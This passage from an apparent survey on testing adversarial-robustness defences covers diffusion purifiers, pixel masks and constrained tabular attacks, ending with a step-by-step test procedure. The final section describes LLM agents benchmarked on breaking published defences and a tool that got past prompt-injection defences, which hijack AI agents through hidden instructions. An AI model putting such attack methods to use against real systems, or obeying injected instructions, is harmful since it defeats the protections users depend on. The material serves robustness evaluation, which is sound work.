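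Kassis and colleagues attribute these failures to the denoiser itself being a network that an attacker can mislead. They prove that following the exact gradient shifts the distribution of purified images towards the wrong class. They do not prove how far a limited perturbation can shift it, so the case rests on the experiments. Du and colleagues also show how much the projection depends on its training data. With a diffusion purifier trained on food photographs instead of CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 82.75% on clean images, but only 7.65% under attack.

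### Purifiers and attacks since 2025

Recent attacks have gone beyond the ℓ∞ budget. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which noise does not easily hide. It caps a learned measure of how different two images look to people, and may change single pixels by more than 8 grey levels. DiffPure and GDMP kept at most 3.13% accuracy under this attack, even with majority voting. *TARO* (2026) proposes a newer diffusion purifier and reports that it is substantially more robust to the same attack, which reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy. That test used 64 images, with results averaged over three trials, because each attack needs 100 steps with 20 random draws per step.

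The compute needed for a proper attack is a recurring obstacle. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that replaced a diffusion purifier with a network trained to imitate it, so that computing gradients would take little compute. The attack failed, probably because the network did not capture how much the purifier's outputs vary. An attack using exact gradients through a weaker purifier with only nine steps succeeded, leaving a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% on 64 images that the system had initially classified correctly. The successful attack took two days on two A100s.

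Some new defences are therefore still tested with approximate gradients. *NADD* (2026) uses shortened denoising and calls it the most precise approximation available. The resulting error may be modest: when Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with a majority vote, robust accuracy was 43.75% under the shortened version and 39.45% under the exact gradient. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness from purification, so the attacker has nothing to average over, and reports better results than earlier purifiers. Its white-box tests use BPDA with 20 or 200 steps. More steps do not correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction, and the 43-point error for DiffPure is a reason to treat those results as loose upper bounds on robustness.

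Researchers also disagree about which attack to use once the gradients are correct. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging gradients over all random draws can mislead an attacker, who should concentrate on the draws that are easiest to exploit. Using corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues found that this approach had no clear benefit on DiffPure and was weaker than the standard attack on GDMP under majority voting. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) states that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and instead uses 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws and exact gradients. However, Du and colleagues measured nearly the same accuracy under APGD (42.75%) and plain PGD (41.76%) when both used exact gradients. Gradient quality seems to matter more than the choice between these two attacks.

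Even with exact gradients, an attack may overestimate a purifier's accuracy if it stops too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on full-size images of web pages that AI agents use to make decisions, and differentiates exactly through every denoising step. On 20 pages from web shops, continuing the attack to 180 iterations and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and a second one's by 15. In a separate check on 10 pages, with a budget of 128/255, the two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. A budget that large lets an attacker turn every page the same uniform grey, which leaves the agent nothing to read, so accuracy that high suggests that the attack still missed perturbations that would have worked.

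## How to test a projection defence

A fair test gives the attacker the access and knowledge a real attacker could have. The attacker's access determines whether resetting the constrained coordinates removes a real threat, and their knowledge determines which attack the tester should run.

### Who can write to the constrained coordinates

If a user uploads an ordinary 32 by 32 picture and the defender's software then inserts the constant pixels, no outsider can alter those pixels. A fair test therefore changes only the 3,072 original values and runs the result through the whole system, including the insertion step. The accuracy is the same whether or not the software resets the inserted pixels afterwards.

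Bai and colleagues ran all their attacks on the expanded image, so the 0.00% accuracy they report without the reset applies only to an attacker who can alter the data after the insertion. Such an attacker could exist if, for example, an app expanded the picture on the user's phone and sent the result to a server. Resetting the inserted pixels on the server would then be a real check, provided the attacker can't alter the data afterwards.

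With MNIST, the user controls the black border when submitting a finished 28 by 28 image, but not when the defender's software cuts out the digit and centres it on a black background.

In tabular data, where each input is a row of named fields, an attacker may be able to alter some fields but not others. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gives the example of credit scoring, where an applicant can alter some fields and the lender computes others internally. Some fields also depend on others. In network traffic records, for example, the number of packets constrains the number of bytes per packet (*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2026).

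Suppose a record lists 1,000 bytes, 10 packets and 100 bytes per packet. An attacker who can submit the whole record changes the number of packets to 20 and leaves bytes per packet at 100. The defender recomputes bytes per packet as 50. The record is consistent again, but bytes per packet differs from its original value because it depends on the packet count, which the attacker chose. This cannot happen with a simple mask, which always resets a constant pixel to the same value.

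### Attacks on botnet traffic

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests classifiers on data of this kind. One of its datasets contains traffic from a university network, some of it produced by a botnet (a group of hijacked computers). An attacker can change 432 of the 756 features in each record, but the record must still satisfy 360 constraints, such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes.

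The researchers attacked botnet records with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, trying to make the classifier accept them as harmless. They counted any attack record that broke a constraint as correctly classified, as if the defender had rejected it. They used a version of PGD adapted to constraints and a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients and instead repeatedly combines and mutates candidate records, keeping the most promising ones.

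| Network design | Accuracy on unattacked botnet records | Under the gradient attack | Under the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

The gradient attack failed on every record, so all five networks would have looked robust if it had been the only test. The genetic algorithm succeeded against TabNet every time. When it ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100, the accuracy of RLN and VIME also fell to zero, while TabTransformer and STG remained robust.

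The order of attack and projection matters here too. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned constraints from data on network intrusions and phishing websites. They ran PGD without enforcing the constraints, and up to 82% of the resulting examples violated them. They then tried to repair each invalid example by changing up to 20% of its features, and counted those they could not repair as correctly classified. This raised accuracy by up to 34%.

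Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that constraints add robustness. But they repaired the examples after the attack, so the gain may be partly due to using an attack that wasn't designed to account for the repair. An attack they designed to change one feature at a time produced far fewer invalid examples, and they could repair nearly all of those. Sheatsley, McDaniel and Papernot (2020) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, because attacks could still succeed when restricted to as few as five randomly chosen features.

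Attacks that ignore the constraints are a poor substitute for attacks that obey them. *TabularBench* found that, for networks with ordinary training, accuracy under one kind of attack was unrelated to accuracy under the other. Even so, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that only 28 studies enforced relationships between features, fewer than for any other kind of constraint. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri (2026) changed traffic features without checking such constraints, and therefore treats the results as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that an attacker could generate the traffic.

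### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner tested detectors of adversarial examples against attackers with no, partial and full knowledge of the defence. An attacker with partial knowledge knows what kind of defence is in place and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute on similar data and attack it, hoping that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the real system.

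One of the detectors was an MNIST network with an extra output class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 change only 10% larger than for an undefended network (2.26 instead of 2.05). An attacker with partial knowledge, who didn't know the parameters, succeeded 98% of the time. The average change rose to 5.3, but attacking an undefended network through a substitute required 5.1, so keeping the parameters secret gave the detector almost no advantage.

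The next table applies the same levels to a projection.

| Attacker's knowledge | How to test it | What low accuracy means | What high accuracy means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack the network without the projection, then project the result | The defence fails even against attackers who ignore it | The projection stops these particular attacks |
| Partial | Attack a substitute that has the same kind of projection | Secret parameters do not protect the system | Secrecy may help, or the substitute may be a poor copy |
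| Full | Attack the real system, projection included | The defence fails against an informed attacker | The defence may be robust, if the attack was strong enough |

Carlini and Wagner consider the partial-knowledge test interesting only when the defence withstands an attacker with no knowledge and fails against one with full knowledge. Otherwise, the result follows from the no-knowledge and full-knowledge tests.

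When the projection is a mask that resets certain coordinates to constants, an attacker needs very little information to get around it. The clean input already holds the right constants, so the attacker only has to leave those coordinates unchanged. Comparing a few ordinary inputs is often enough to find the coordinates. An attacker who can query the system can also detect the reset by changing a border pixel by a large amount and checking whether the output scores stay exactly the same.

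### When an oblivious result is useful

An oblivious test is an easy way to diagnose a weakness, and Bai and colleagues used it for this purpose. If accuracy stays near zero after the reset, the changes to the signal coordinates were enough on their own to cause the errors, and the defence has failed even without an adaptive attack. If accuracy recovers, those particular perturbations depended on the constrained coordinates.

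The result also matters if real attackers cannot learn of the preprocessing. For example, an attacker might compute perturbations on a public copy of a network and submit them to a private service that adds a reset. The protection lasts only until the attacker suspects the reset.

Some attacks, such as FGSM under an ℓ∞ budget, work against a mask even when the attacker does not know about it. An oblivious evaluation should therefore include a one-step attack and multi-step attacks with several step counts, and report the lowest accuracy. Bai and colleagues report no one-step attack.

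### A test procedure

The following steps test a projection against an attacker with full knowledge.

1. Attack the whole system, projection included. This avoids measuring an attack on the wrong network. For expanded images, the simplest method is to attack the original 32 by 32 picture and treat the insertion of constants as the network's first layer. AutoAttack then stops working on an image only once it has fooled the defended system. The benefit can be large. The gradient attack of Simonetto and colleagues recomputes dependent features after every step, much as a defender would. Against TabNet on loan applications, this lowered accuracy from 30.4% to 6.3%, though it made almost no difference on their phishing and hospital data.

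2. For a mask, restrict the perturbation to the signal coordinates. This avoids wasting an ℓ2 budget. In Bai and colleagues' main setting, 24 of every 25 pixels are inserted ones, so a random starting perturbation of length 0.5 puts a length of only about 0.1 into the original pixels. The rest has no effect on the output but still counts towards the budget. A projection onto principal components needs more care. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker should not confine the perturbation to the subspace, because a change that starts outside it can become larger in some pixels when the defender projects it.

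3. Start the attack from several points. This catches a search that gets stuck. On phishing addresses, the gradient attack of Simonetto and colleagues reduced TabNet's accuracy to 29.7% when it started only from the clean input and 27.6% when it started only from a random point. Using both starts reduced it to 19.3%.

4. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. This avoids hiding a successful attack in an average. If two attacks each leave an accuracy of 80% but fool different images, only 60% of the images withstand both. Adding a useless third attack would raise the average but not this figure. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy in this way, taking the worst result for each image.

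5. Compare one-step attacks with many-step attacks, and try random changes as well. This catches gradients that lead the attack astray. Once the attack includes the projection, extra steps should lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget should not turn up adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none.

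6. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. This catches an attack that has stopped working. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace all the signal pixels with those of a picture from another class, so accuracy that levels off well above zero means that the attack is failing. Accuracy that rises with the budget is another sign of failure, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the ℓ2 budget from 1.0 to 5.0 on loan applications, the accuracy of STG under their combined attack rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. Tabular data can be a genuine exception to the rule that accuracy must reach zero, because the features that an attacker cannot change may be enough to identify the class.

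7. Compare the result with the same kind of network trained without the defence. This avoids crediting the defence for repairing damage that it caused. Bai and colleagues' ordinary network, which had no inserted pixels, kept 0.07% accuracy under PGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack. The expanded network with the reset is an improvement only if its accuracy under an adaptive attack is higher than that. The choice of comparison also affects the apparent cost of a defence. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models was on average 12.0 points below that of the best undefended model, but only 7.6 points below that of undefended models with the same or a similar architecture.

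8. Report clean accuracy on every class, and the cost in computation. This catches a classifier that looks robust because it nearly always gives the same answer. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only phishing addresses in their phishing data. Adversarial training raised TabNet's accuracy on these from 93.4% to 99.5% without an attack and from 11.0% to 91.8% under attack. A classifier that called every address phishing would score 100% on both, so these figures need to come with the accuracy on legitimate addresses.

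A defence that rejects inputs for breaking learned constraints can also reject unattacked inputs. In Sheatsley and colleagues' tests, 1.7% of unattacked network records and 0.45% of unattacked phishing examples broke constraints learned from the training data. A mask with exact constants avoids this problem, but the expanded images in Bai and colleagues' main setting have 25 times as many pixels as the originals, so the convolutional layers need about 25 times as much computation.

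### The scale for CIFAR-10

In Bunzel's July 2026 analysis, the top CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, with a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack.

The leaderboard figures come from attacks on the complete defended model. The 86% that Bai and colleagues report without adversarial training comes from attacking one network and testing another, so it is not comparable with those figures.

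Even a standard attack on the complete model may not be enough. The maintainers of RobustBench regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and they invite outside researchers to submit adaptive tests, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. They also note that adaptive tests take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

### Automating the adaptive test

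Language models may reduce that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the code of 75 defences and asked them to produce adversarial images. The agents had to run the defended classifier, make it differentiable, check the gradient with FGSM and then build an iterative attack. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half its clean value.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. On 51 defences in their original research code, the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke only 11. The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. These models were released in early 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do much better.

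*Auto-ART* (2026) automates checks for these warning signs. It screens a model for masked gradients before the main attacks, and looks for a suspicious gap in results between attacks that use the network's internals and attacks that do not. The same approach is spreading to defences against prompt injection, where hidden instructions in outside data hijack an AI agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) found ways past four of five defences that had stopped nearly all of a benchmark's fixed attacks.

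A fixed mask should be one of the easier defences to test automatically, because it isn't difficult to get a masked classifier working or to make it differentiable. On the original research code, the best agent failed at the first step for 20 of the 51 defences and at the second for another 9.
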